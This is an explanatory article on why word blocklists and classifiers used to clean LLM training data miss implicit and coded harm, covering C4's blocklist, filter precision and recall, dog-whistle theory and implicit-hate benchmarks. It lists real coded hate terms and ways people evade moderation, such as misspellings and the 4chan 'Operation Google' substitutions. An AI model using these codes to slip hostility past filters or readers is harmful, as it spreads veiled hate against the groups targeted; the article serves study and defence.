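# Coded and Implied Harm in AI Training Text, and Why Word Filters Miss It

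## How harmful text is removed from training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, called a corpus. This stage, pretraining, is the first and largest part of training. Most of a corpus comes from the public web, so it contains slurs, threats, pornography and propaganda along with recipes and court reports, and a model can learn to reproduce any of it. Developers therefore try to remove harmful pages before training starts. Later, in post-training, they shape how the model behaves, for example by teaching it to refuse some requests.

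Harmful text is much easier to find when the harm is explicit, meaning that it shows in the words themselves, as in "People from that village are idiots." Harm is implicit when the reader has to infer it, as in "Funny how umbrellas go missing whenever people from that village come to visit." That sentence accuses a whole village of theft without using an insulting word. Stereotype and irony can work this way, and so can dog whistles, which are expressions with an ordinary meaning for most readers and a second meaning for an in-group. A program that searches pages for insults will find "idiots" but miss the sentence about umbrellas.

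### From web page to corpus

Training text usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the archive yields about 20 terabytes of extracted text a month, most of which is not natural language but material such as menus, error messages and duplicated text. Much filtering therefore removes useless text rather than harmful text. According to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), developers usually filter for quality, then remove duplicates, then filter out toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language.

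*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, describes the process in unusual detail. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. It removed pages whose web addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, pages with common spam phrases, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. Two small classifiers then sorted the pages into 24 topics and graded their quality. The team used those labels to choose its final mix, which contains 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those it started with.

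Harmful text can drop out at several stages, starting with the choice of sources. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports and notes that BERT's developers trained this early language model only on Wikipedia and a collection of books, with no further filtering. OpenWebText, a training corpus, was built from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times.

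Web-address lists are used to exclude whole sites. Schools normally use one such list, UT1, to restrict pupils' internet access. Its adult section has roughly 3.7 million entries, added by both people and automated crawlers, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). *GlotCC* (2024), which presents a corpus for minority languages, uses UT1 to label sites but leaves removal to users, mainly because the list wrongly includes harmless sites. Filtering by address also relies on a page's host and ignores its text.

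Toxicity classifiers score text by how likely it is to be abusive. They are trained on a large number of comments that people have labeled abusive or harmless. Jigsaw, the company behind the widely used Perspective API, defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition fits comment sections better than the web at large. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective to filter a corpus. They cautioned that this notion of toxicity covers only one aspect of harm, since a model can still perpetuate stereotypes or show a bias that emerges only over many texts.

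Quality filters are meant to remove badly written text rather than harmful text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText and removed pages that were too unlike them. Such filters often remove abusive pages along with other badly written ones, but they may keep a polished essay full of insinuation.

### The Shutterstock list and C4

The word blocklist is the oldest tool in regular use. The best documented example is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which the stock-photo company Shutterstock used to keep embarrassing suggestions out of its search autocompletion and recommendations. Shutterstock chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It called the contents subjective, a best guess that varies with culture and language, and invited the public to add words. The list came to cover 28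 languages and regional varieties. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the public repository to March 2012.

An overlong list does little harm in autocompletion, because a user can still type "sex" if the search box fails to suggest it. In 2019, Raffel and colleagues at Google used Shutterstock's list to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which they built from Common Crawl's April 2019 text to train their T5 models. They removed any page that contained any word on the list. They also discarded pages with fewer than five sentences, pages containing a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) and pages with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum". From the remaining pages, they kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and had at least three words. They deleted repeated passages and kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English.

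The word-list rule removed a whole page if it contained a single listed word, wherever the word appeared and whatever the rest of the page was about. Because "sex" is on the list, the rule would remove a long guide to employment law for one mention of sex discrimination, but it would keep a page that implied harm without using a listed word.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist cut the number of documents from 395 million to 365 million, a loss of under 8%, but it cut the number of tokens (the words and word-pieces that models process) from 198 billion to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a forbidden word.

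The list still spread to other datasets. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) records the same rule for mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4. A successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, merges other lists into a collection of more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and its compilers describe the original as no longer maintained. Other developers wrote their own lists. Those behind *Fietje* (2024), a Dutch model, excluded every document containing a word from a list in which they knowingly included ambiguous terms such as *zak*, which is both an insult and the ordinary word for a bag. In the documentation, they call the list strict and promise a later version that relies on more than words.

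### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can make two kinds of error, keeping harmful pages and removing harmless ones, and researchers measure them separately. In an invented example, a word list filters 1,000 pages, of which 20 are explicitly harmful and 30 are implicitly harmful.

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Kept | 32 | 928 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

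Precision is the share of flagged pages that really are harmful: 18 of 40, or 45%. The other 22 are over-removal. Recall is the share of harmful pages that the filter flags: 18 of 50, or 36%. F1 combines the two into one score between 0 and 1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.45 × 0.36 / 0.81 = 0.40

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter must do well on both to score well. Accuracy would be a poor guide here, because this filter is right on 946 of 1,000 pages, while a filter that removed nothing would be right on 950.

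An overall recall figure can also hide which kinds of harm the list misses. If all 18 pages that the list caught were explicit, its recall is 90% on explicit harm and zero on implicit harm. Anyone who tested the list only on pages full of slurs would conclude that it works very well.

Unlike a word list such as C4's, which either flags a page or doesn't, a classifier gives each page a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which to remove text. Lowering the threshold catches at least as many harmful pages, but it usually removes more harmless ones too. Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 with Perspective scores, which run from 0 to 1, and kept 85% of the documents at a threshold of 0.2, 57% at 0.1 and only 22% at 0.05.

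### Why word lists lasted, and what critics said they miss

The most obvious reason to use a word list is that checking a page against it requires no model and almost no computing time, which matters when a corpus contains trillions of tokens. Zhou, in *Negative words can be harmful*, calls word lists fundamentally problematic because toxicity depends on context, but grants that they are convenient and easy to scale. Even the Olmo 3 team, which has far more computing power than most, replaced its original topic classifier with a simpler one to save time.

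Word lists are also more transparent than classifiers, whose scores don't explain why a page was removed. Anyone can read a list, see why it removed a page, and rerun the filtering without it. Dodge and colleagues measured the effect of C4's list this way.

They nevertheless recommended against using blocklists for web corpora. They wrote that people can express hateful or lewd content without any negative keyword, through innuendo or microaggressions (small, often indirect slights), and that whether a "bad" word offends depends heavily on who uses it and where. Adding words to a list can catch more implied harm only by also blocking more harmless uses of those words. To catch the umbrella sentence, a list would have to ban "umbrellas", "visit" or "village".

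Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), working at the AI company Cohere, also observed in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* that blocklists remove pages with simple hateful text, such as slurs, but miss hateful pages that avoid the listed words. They proposed a partial replacement based on a language model's estimates of how likely one piece of text is to follow another. They first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) on 366 gigabytes of web text, including C4. Then they wrote trigger phrases, short statements of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as a slogan typical of white supremacist writing. They added each phrase *t* to an excerpt *d* from the start of every document and computed log p(*t* | *d*), the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the phrase after that excerpt. A high value means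 that the phrase would be an unsurprising next line, which suggests that the page expresses similar views. They removed a document if its highest value across all the phrases exceeded −4.0.

This method can flag a page with no slur in it, and it found text that other filters passed, including Perspective, which missed most of what it removed. Eleven colleagues read and labelled a sample of documents. Of those the method flagged for removal, 9.43% were harmful, compared with 0.66% of those it would have kept. Flagged documents were therefore about fourteen times as likely to be harmful, but 9.43% is a low precision, as the table above defines the term. About 83% of the flagged documents were harmless, and nearly 6% explained or opposed hateful views. If the flagged group was the top tenth of the corpus, as the description suggests, recall was about 61%.

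The method had other limits. It was applied only to the opening of each page, and smaller models, which need less computing power, did not reliably find the right text. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, perhaps because the corpus leaned towards news. Someone also had to know the rhetoric well enough to write it down in advance, which is difficult with codes meant to escape outsiders. Ngo and colleagues still used a word list as a first step, after editing it so that it would not remove mentions of identities such as "asian" or "canadian".

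### What developers disclose about current models

Developers of the leading models now describe classifiers more often than word lists, but only briefly. In its 2024 system card (a public safety report) for GPT-4o, OpenAI listed hateful content among the material it filtered from training data, but conceded that filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI reported using its Moderation API, a classifier it also offers to outside developers, together with other safety classifiers to filter out "harmful or sensitive content", giving sexual material involving minors as an example. The August 2026 wording for its GPT-5.6 models is much the same. OpenAI no longer names hateful content in these later descriptions, though it may well still fall under "harmful".

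Some evidence suggests that sexual material is easier to detect than hate. In OpenAI's published tests, its moderation model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.950 for sexual content, 0.790 for hate and 0.711 for threatening hate. This measure summarises performance over all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1. It also depends on how common each category is in the test data, so the gap is suggestive at most.

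Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, following a template from the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl among the sources and states that measures against illegal content "may include" automated filtering, keyword-based rules, matching against known files and model-based classifiers. A leading model of 2026 may therefore still rely partly on word lists, though the summary does not confirm it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, covers the subject in one sentence, which mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, lists deduplication and classification among the company's cleaning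 methods but does not specify what the classifiers look for.

Outside reviewers have found such answers lacking in detail. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a method for grading the summaries. The accompanying website, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, covers 80 summaries, reports vague and incomplete information in them, and lists 46 models with no summary. The lab gave Google's summary for its Gemma 4 models a C, mostly because it offered general statements where the template requires detail. Fuller answers might still reveal little about coded harm, because the template's question on removal concerns illegal content and much insinuation is lawful.

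Open developers disclose more about their filtering. In its main account of how web pages were prepared, *Olmo 3* describes only one step aimed at objectionable material, a blocklist of spam and adult web addresses. That account mentions no toxicity classifier, although the Allen Institute for AI had used one for its earlier corpus, Dolma. A hostile essay in clean English, on a site with no adult content, could pass every step described there.

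## Linguistic theory: how ordinary words carry coded harm

Linguists, philosophers and political scientists have studied, mostly in American politics, how speakers convey a hostile message in words that look harmless. They disagree about whether the hostility comes from a second meaning of the word, a signal about the speaker, or something the listener already believes. The answer matters for filtering because a word list can only act on the words.

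### A dog whistle step by step

In a 2019 speech, the Republican senator Josh Hawley attacked a "cosmopolitan elite" and called for an end to "the cosmopolitan experiment". To most people "cosmopolitan" means worldly or well travelled. Antisemites have also long used it for Jews, whom they accuse of having no loyalty to the country they live in. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, use the word to explain how a dog whistle works, following a model by the linguists Henderson and McCready (2018), in *How dogwhistles work*:

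1. The speaker utters a sentence with an ordinary meaning, here a complaint about worldly people. The choice of word also signals a persona, the kind of person the speaker is or wants to appear to be.
2. The in-group picks up both. Listeners who know the word from antisemitic talk take the speaker for one of their own, and so understand "cosmopolitan" as "Jewish".
3. The out-group picks up only the sentence and takes it literally.
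4. If anyone objects, the speaker can insist on the literal meaning.

These steps explain how the word can carry an attack on Jews, but they can't show that Hawley intended one. Someone thinking only of well-travelled people could have given the same speech.

A denial by Paul Ryan in 2014 shows how the last step works. Ryan, then a Republican congressman, had spoken of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular", and of generations of men not working. Barbara Lee, a Democratic congresswoman, called "inner city" and "culture" code words for "black". Ryan replied that the remark had "nothing to do with race" and that he was talking about poverty, including rural poverty.

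In *Code words in political discourse*, the philosopher Khoo (2017) points out that such a denial also protects listeners. He builds on the political scientist Tali Mendelberg, who argued that after the 1960s most white Americans no longer wanted to seem racist, even to themselves. A voter who opposes a welfare programme because it helps Black people can say, and perhaps believe, that they object to its cost.

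Even people who recognize a code may keep quiet about it. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine explains that accusing someone of breaking a social norm is risky when others might think the accusation unfair. If listeners know they disagree about whether a remark was racist, fewer of them will challenge it.

Khoo suggests that Lee would have done better to leave out Ryan's intentions. She could have said that many people believe inner cities are mostly poor and Black, so they would take the remark to be about Black people whatever Ryan meant. Ryan could not have answered that by explaining what he had in mind.

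### Three theories of "inner city"

An experiment published in 2007 by the political scientist Ismail White is a good test of the theories. White first measured participants' racial prejudice by asking how well words such as "hardworking" and "lazy" described Black and white people. Participants then read an invented news story in which a Democratic congressman defended food stamps. Depending on the version, he said the programme helped "African American", "inner city", "poor" or simply "American" families.

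Only the "inner city" version made prejudice a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to food stamps among white participants. In that version, the most prejudiced participants were less than half as supportive of more spending as the least prejudiced. Naming African Americans outright had no such effect, so the phrase can't simply be a politer way of naming them.

In Henderson and McCready's account, a Type I dog whistle signals only the speaker's persona. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" of the American people, a phrase from a hymn. Evangelical Christians could recognise Bush as one of them, while other listeners heard ordinary speechwriting. A Type II dog whistle also changes what the sentence implies. For example, "inner city" suggests that the people in question are Black.

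The persona part of this account fits Ryan's remark better than it fits White's experiment. A Democrat defending food stamps is unlikely to be signalling hostility to Black people, yet the phrase still had its effect. The prejudiced readers probably weren't responding to a feeling that the congressman was on their side.

Khoo's theory does without the persona and the second meaning. In his phrase, code words "are not code for anything". The listener combines what the speaker said with something the listener already believed:

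- **Statement:** Food stamps help inner city families.
- **Existing belief:** Inner city families are mostly poor and Black.
- **Inference:** Food stamps mostly help poor Black families.

The speaker doesn't have to intend the inference or even know about the belief. That fits White's congressman well. It also explains why the "African American" version, which left prejudiced readers without a non-racial reason to give for their opposition, worked differently.

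Khoo supports the theory with two tests of meaning. The first is for ambiguity. "Funny" can mean humorous or strange, so a man can be funny but not humorous. If "inner city" could also mean "poor and Black", then an inner city pastor could live and work entirely in the suburbs, but that sounds like a contradiction.

The second test checks whether a word always carries a background meaning. The philosopher Jason Stanley had proposed that words such as "welfare" do. "John stopped smoking" carries the background meaning that John used to smoke, so a speaker who adds that John never smoked contradicts himself. But a speaker can say without contradiction that food stamps help many inner city families, most of them white, even if the listener thinks the claim is false. Khoo concludes that race isn't part of the meaning of "inner city".

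One objection is that if beliefs about inner cities fully explain the phrase's effect, "densely populated, high-crime urban areas" should have the same effect, and it may well not. Khoo replies that people can believe different things about a place depending on how they think of it, so the familiar phrase might call up a racial belief that the clinical one does not. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since it no longer counts against the theory if a substitute phrase lacks the effect.

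Khoo's theory also fits some codes better than others. In a scheme known as Operation Google, users of the forum 4chan agreed to replace slurs with names such as "Skype" and "Yahoo". No existing belief about a video-calling service leads a listener to the intended group, so insiders have to learn a second, coded meaning for the word.

In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, Saul (2018) distinguishes two kinds of dog whistle. With an overt dog whistle, the target audience recognises the hidden message, as evangelicals did with "wonder-working power". A covert dog whistle influences people who don't notice it. Either kind can be intentional or unintentional, because people can repeat a phrase without knowing its effect.

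On this view, "inner city" is covert, and White's congressman used it unintentionally. Saul's main evidence is a 2005 experiment by Hurwitz and Peffley, who asked whether the government should spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on programmes against poverty. Racial attitudes played no part in answers to this version. When the question said "violent inner city criminals", people with negative views of Black people leaned towards prisons, and people with positive views leaned away from them. Saul infers that the phrase lets people's existing attitudes influence an answer they would not otherwise affect, without conveying any particular claim.

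A covert dog whistle should therefore fail once people notice it, because they then check their reaction against their belief in equality. Mendelberg's experiments support this. Viewers' racial resentment was closely related to their policy preferences after they saw an advertisement with an implicit racial message, but not after they saw one with an explicit message.

Khoo and Saul agree that the audience supplies the prejudice, but a listener might reason from a belief or react to an association. Khoo proposes two ways to tell which. The congressman could mention "inner city" only to complain that opponents use the phrase to scare voters, or the words could flash on a screen too briefly for anyone to read. An effect in either case would suggest association, because the audience would have no claim about inner cities to reason from. Khoo thought there was too little evidence to decide and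 held his own theory provisionally.

*Dogwhistles as Inferences in Interaction* (Breitholtz and Cooper, 2021) combines Khoo's inferences with Henderson and McCready's account of communication. Khoo allows that some inferences rest on beliefs about a word rather than about the thing it names, which makes persona signalling a kind of inference. For example, someone who knows that evangelicals say "wonder-working power" can infer that Bush is an evangelical when he uses the phrase, much as a listener infers from an accent that a speaker comes from the South.

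A coded word such as "welfare" doesn't always have its coded effect. Saul imagines a case where it doesn't, in which a Black speaker tells a Black audience about a mother who lived on welfare while she studied engineering.

Valentino and colleagues showed the same thing with pictures in an experiment published in 2002. Political advertisements that criticised government spending increased the influence of racial resentment on viewers' choice of candidate, even when the pictures had nothing to do with race. The effect disappeared when the advertisements showed Black families alongside praise for hard-working Americans.

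### What is and isn't a dog whistle

Dog whistles are easy to confuse with other kinds of indirect speech. A euphemism, such as "passed away" for "died", softens a meaning that everyone understands. Irony works only if listeners realise that the speaker doesn't mean the sentence literally, whereas a dog whistle depends on most listeners accepting its literal meaning.

A stereotype is a belief about a group. Speakers can state it openly or leave listeners to infer it, as in the earlier sentence about missing umbrellas. That sentence is an insinuation but not a dog whistle, because any attentive reader can work out the accusation. Misspellings meant to avoid moderation, such as "1d10ts" for "idiots", hide a word from software, but people can usually still read it.

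In practice these overlap. According to *Deconstructing racial code words*, racial codes often work through euphemism and metonymy, which is referring to something by naming something connected with it, as when "inner city" stands for the people who live there. The Operation Google words were ordinary names that served the same purpose as a misspelling. The linguistic anthropologist Mendoza-Denton (2023) discusses innuendo, sarcasm and dog whistles together, as ways for politicians to convey unstated meanings to some listeners.

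Fus-Holmedal (2025) argues in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability* that generic stereotypes and racial figleaves share the deniability of dog whistles. Generic stereotypes are sweeping statements about a group. Racial figleaves are remarks that provide cover for a racist one, such as "I'm not racist, but."

Many coded messages do no harm. Saul mentions jokes for parents in children's cartoons, such as a Bugs Bunny reference to *Last Tango in Paris*. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that tools for detecting codes could be misused, because people living under authoritarian governments use coded language to get past censors and marginalised groups may use it for their own safety.

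Some words also began in the group they are now used against. *Goy*, a Yiddish word for a non-Jew, has become an in-group signal among antisemites, and "baby mama" came from African American English before others used it as a racist code. Blocking such words would remove ordinary speech by the people the filter is meant to protect.

### A glossary of 340 codes

Most theoretical work discusses a handful of phrases. To study more, Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, with more than 1,000 variant forms. They collected the entries from academic papers, news coverage, blogs and public wikis. Each entry gives the hidden meaning, an explanation from a linked source and at least one real example with its speaker, date and setting. They also used the glossary to test GPT-3 and Perspective API.

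They classify each entry in three ways. Register separates codes from mainstream politics or offline life, such as "family values" (193 entries), from those that began on the internet, such as "cuckservative" (147). Persona is the in-group identity that the speaker signals. Type extends Henderson and McCready's division into 13 subtypes, which fall into three broad families:

| Family | Examples | Entries |
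|---|---|---|
| Persona signals (Type I) | "wonder-working power", triple parentheses | 87 |
| Coded concepts (Type II) | "law and order", "New World Order" | 118 |
| Stand-ins for a target group (Type II) | "cosmopolitan", "inner city", "George Soros" | 135 |

The stand-ins show how much codes depend on existing prejudice. Ninety-eight of the 135 rest on a stereotype about the group, and another 10 are people or institutions that represent it, as the financier George Soros does for antisemites. The other 27 are arbitrary substitutes or words chosen for their sound, like the Operation Google names. A newcomer would have to learn those 27, but could guess many of the others from the stereotype alone.

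The racist (76 entries), transphobic (73) and antisemitic (73) personas account for about two-thirds of the glossary. The white supremacist persona follows with 48. Misogyny has only one entry, which more likely reflects where the compilers looked than how rare such codes are.

Some entries are open to dispute. The glossary lists "sex-based rights" as a transphobic dog whistle whose hidden meaning is that trans people threaten other women's rights. The explanation comes from a post on the blogging site Medium, and many people who use the phrase would reject it. Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge that they are outsiders to nearly all the groups they describe, and that insiders have little reason to check the work, since that would expose their codes.

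The glossary also treats every term as either a dog whistle or not, although some codes are much better established than others. Its compilers warn that most terms also have innocent meanings, which may be more common. "Bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" are both used as antisemitic codes, but people nearly always mean the profession and the institution, so a filter that blocked every term in the glossary would remove most writing about finance.

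### Why codes wear out

A code has to spread among insiders to be useful, but outsiders become more likely to learn it as more people know it. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes this as a life cycle of rise and decline, in which speakers balance the benefit they expect against how easily they can deny the controversial meaning.

The best-known decline is that of "Willie Horton". William Horton, a Black man, was serving a life sentence for murder in Massachusetts when he escaped during a weekend release from prison. He attacked a couple in their home, raping the woman and stabbing the man. Michael Dukakis, who ran for president against George H. W. Bush in 1988, had supported the release programme as the state's governor. Bush's campaign made Horton a central issue and called him "Willie", a nickname that Khoo says Horton never used. The advertisement that Saul describes showed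 Horton's photograph but did not mention race.

Dukakis had been well ahead in the polls, but his lead collapsed. Late in the campaign, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist, and Dukakis began to recover, though he still lost. Mendelsohn and colleagues write that the advertisement propelled Bush to victory. Saul is more careful and puts more weight on data about individual voters, since the polls could have moved for other reasons. The more voters saw of the advertisement, the more strongly their racial resentment correlated with support for Bush. This correlation began to weaken after Jackson spoke.

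The original advertisement ran only briefly in a small area, but journalists did much to spread it by replaying it in news reports on crime and negative campaigning. Saul calls such repetitions amplifier dog whistles. Reporters can also repeat a code in print without hostile intent, and their articles end up in web archives.

Mendelsohn and colleagues looked for traces of this history in the US Congressional Record by searching speeches from 1920 to 2020 for the racial terms in their glossary. The share of speeches containing at least one of these terms began to rise in the civil rights era, after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954. It kept rising until the 1990s and stayed high after that.

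They also averaged the political positions of the members who used each term, based on how those members voted. For most racial terms, the average became more conservative over time, starting in the 1960s for "property rights" and only in the 1990s for "welfare reform". The average for "Willie Horton" was extremely conservative in 1988 but soon became much more liberal.

The most likely explanation is that liberals kept citing the advertisement as an example of racist campaigning after conservatives had stopped using the name. The search can't confirm this, because it counted every occurrence of a term, whether coded, literal or critical. Mendelsohn and colleagues present the study as an illustration of known history rather than a new finding. It still shows a problem for blocklists, because by the time a code is well enough known to be listed, many of the pages that contain it may be explaining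 or condemning it.

New codes then replace the old ones. According to the essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, exposing "inner city" made it harder to use as a code, but speakers can easily find substitutes. The Republican strategist Lee Atwater, whom Saul quotes, described such a sequence in politics. He said that in 1954 a politician could repeat a racial slur. By 1968 the slur had become a liability, so politicians talked about "forced busing" and "states' rights", and later about cutting taxes. With each change, the words referred less directly to race and became harder to ban.

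Codes can also fall out of use because speakers no longer need them. O'Donnell (2020), in *When Code Words Aren't Coded*, observes that politicians now often express quite explicit racism in mainstream debate, which theories of coded speech don't explain. Saul at first assumed that a dog whistle would fail if listeners recognised it as racist, but doubted this after Donald Trump's rise. Coded and explicit harm can therefore coexist, and a fall in one doesn't mean that overall hostility has fallen.

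### What it would cost to block a coded word

Suppose a slur and a coded word each appear in 10,000 documents of a corpus. The slur is harmful in 6,000 of its documents, and the coded word in only 200. The slur's other 4,000 documents include novels, court reports and accounts by people who suffered the abuse.

| | Slur | Coded word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed by blocking | 6,000 | 200 |
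| Harmless documents removed by blocking | 4,000 | 9,800 |
| Precision | 60% | 2% |
| Harmless documents lost per harmful one | 0.67 | 49 |

Blocking either word removes every harmful use of it, so recall is 100% in both cases. But to justify blocking the coded word, a developer would have to think it worth losing 49 harmless documents to remove one harmful one. Blocking the slur loses, on average, less than one harmless document for each harmful one removed.

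Leaving the coded word unblocked keeps 200 harmful documents in the training text, compared with 6,000 for the slur. But if all 340 glossary entries followed the same pattern as the coded word, and no document contained two of them, leaving them all unblocked would keep 68,000 harmful documents. Blocking them all would remove about 3.3 million harmless ones.

The same problem arises when researchers search for real codes. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) searched congressional speeches and 45 controversial Reddit forums for terms from the glossary. The search returned more than 7 million passages but could not separate coded uses from innocent ones. "Soy", for instance, is usually a food, but in some forums it mocks liberal men as weak and effeminate.

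A filter that reads the whole sentence should do better, but the rarity of harmful uses still limits its precision. If it caught 90% of the coded uses and wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent ones, it would remove 180 harmful documents and 490 harmless ones, for a precision of 27%. To match the 60% that simple blocking achieves for the slur, it could wrongly flag no more than 120 of the 9,800 innocent documents, or about 1.2%.

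## Detection tests: how well machines recognise coded harm

A program that reads whole sentences might catch harm that a word list misses. Researchers have tested this with tasks that vary widely in difficulty. The easiest is to score a single sentence for toxicity. The harder tasks are to explain a known code, to judge whether a speaker is using it in its coded sense, and to discover codes nobody has listed. A pretraining filter has the even harder task of classifying whole web pages, where a hateful sentence may be a quotation in a news report.

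### Scoring a sentence

In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues ran the simplest test, on Perspective API. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate-speech detectors. They filled the gap in each with a slur, an ordinary name for a group or a dog whistle, which gave 7,665 sentences. Perspective gave the dog-whistle versions lower toxicity scores on average than the versions with slurs or ordinary names, whether the terms were racist, antisemitic or transphobic.

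Slurs also scored lower on average than ordinary group names, with the widest gap for antisemitic slurs. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not have recognised some slurs as words for a group of people. If so, the classifier depended partly on a familiar group name appearing next to hostile words, and it also missed some explicit harm.

The templates were openly hateful apart from the word in the gap. Real dog whistles often appear in sentences with no hostile wording, like Hawley's complaint about a "cosmopolitan elite", so the test probably understates how much coded text Perspective would miss. Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* that Perspective is being phased out, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

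Two larger test sets cover implicit hate in general, including insinuations that use no established code. Latent Hatred, from 2021, consists of tweets from the accounts of American extremist groups. *When to Invoke* (2026) gives its size as 22,056 tweets, of which 6,346 are implicitly hateful. Each implicitly hateful tweet comes with a plain statement of what it implies. For the sentence about missing umbrellas, the statement might be "people from that village are thieves".

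The ToxiGen dataset (2022) contains about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. ToxiGen's developers used a language model to write them and steered it towards statements that would be hard to classify. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), standard classifiers do worse on this implicit material than on explicit hate, and even GPT-4o often misreads hate expressed through metaphor.

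Recent scores on implicit hate are still modest. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, August 2026) compared a dozen methods on four sets of comments. The table gives scores for four of the methods on the two English sets, SBIC and LHd (apparently Latent Hatred).

| Method | LHd accuracy | LHd F1 | SBIC accuracy | SBIC F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, a small model trained on comments from banned Reddit communities | 63% | 0.63 | 68% | 0.68 |
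| GPT-4 with a written instruction | 64% | 0.66 | 75% | 0.76 |
| DuPL, which has a large model debate possible hidden meanings | 67% | 0.74 | 80% | 0.81 |
| FAID, the method that Wang and colleagues propose | 70% | 0.71 | 82% | 0.82 |

GPT-4's F1 of 0.66 on LHd is not impressive, because a program that called every comment hateful would score 0.67 on a set split evenly between hateful and harmless comments. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and the leading models of late 2026 might do considerably better.

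FAID first sorts comments by what a reader needs in order to understand them. Some can be understood from their words alone. Others depend on a hidden reference, as in "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which can allude to enslaved people thrown overboard from ships. A third kind depends on missing context, as when a comment calls a woman "brave" for wearing something.

One comment that FAID got wrong was "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities." The human label was hateful, because the sentence can refer to the persecution of a minority. But a scout leader could write the same sentence to parents. Neither a machine nor a person could reliably tell which meaning was intended without knowing who wrote it and to whom. Sentences that can't be judged alone may therefore account for part of the gap between these scores and a perfect one.

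Newer models are also more accurate for some groups than for others. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label 7,838 texts written by older language models and already labelled by people. Its F1 was 0.865, almost the same as the 0.864 of TweetHate, a specialist classifier. GPT-5-mini's F1 was 0.959 for texts about Christians, but only 0.761 for texts about Black people and 0.754 for texts about Asian people. It labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and only 270 hateful texts harmless, so a filter built on it would be more likely to remove harmless text than to miss hate.

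*SoftHateBench* (2026) concentrates on hostility that is presented as a reasoned argument and stays within a platform's rules, whereas nobody had chosen the earlier texts for being implicit. According to Becker and colleagues' summary, many systems that detect explicit hate fail on these subtler versions. A polished hostile essay that passes a quality filter could therefore pass a hate classifier too.

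### Explaining a known code

A machine could miss a coded sentence because it lacks information about the code or because it fails to use the information it has. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested for the first problem separately by asking GPT-3 what terms from their glossary meant. They tried 480 forms of the terms, each with 12 versions of the prompt (the text given to the model), producing 5,760 answers. Some prompts began with a definition of a dog whistle, and some asked what the term "secretly" means. One of the researchers checked every answer for the covert meaning.

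| Share of answers giving the covert meaning | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

The 8.5% is the most relevant figure for a filter, since a filter has no advance information about which words are suspicious. Yet GPT-3 gave the right meaning at least once for 80.3% of the codes. It had evidently learned something about most of them in training, but usually gave the meaning only when the prompt hinted at a hidden one.

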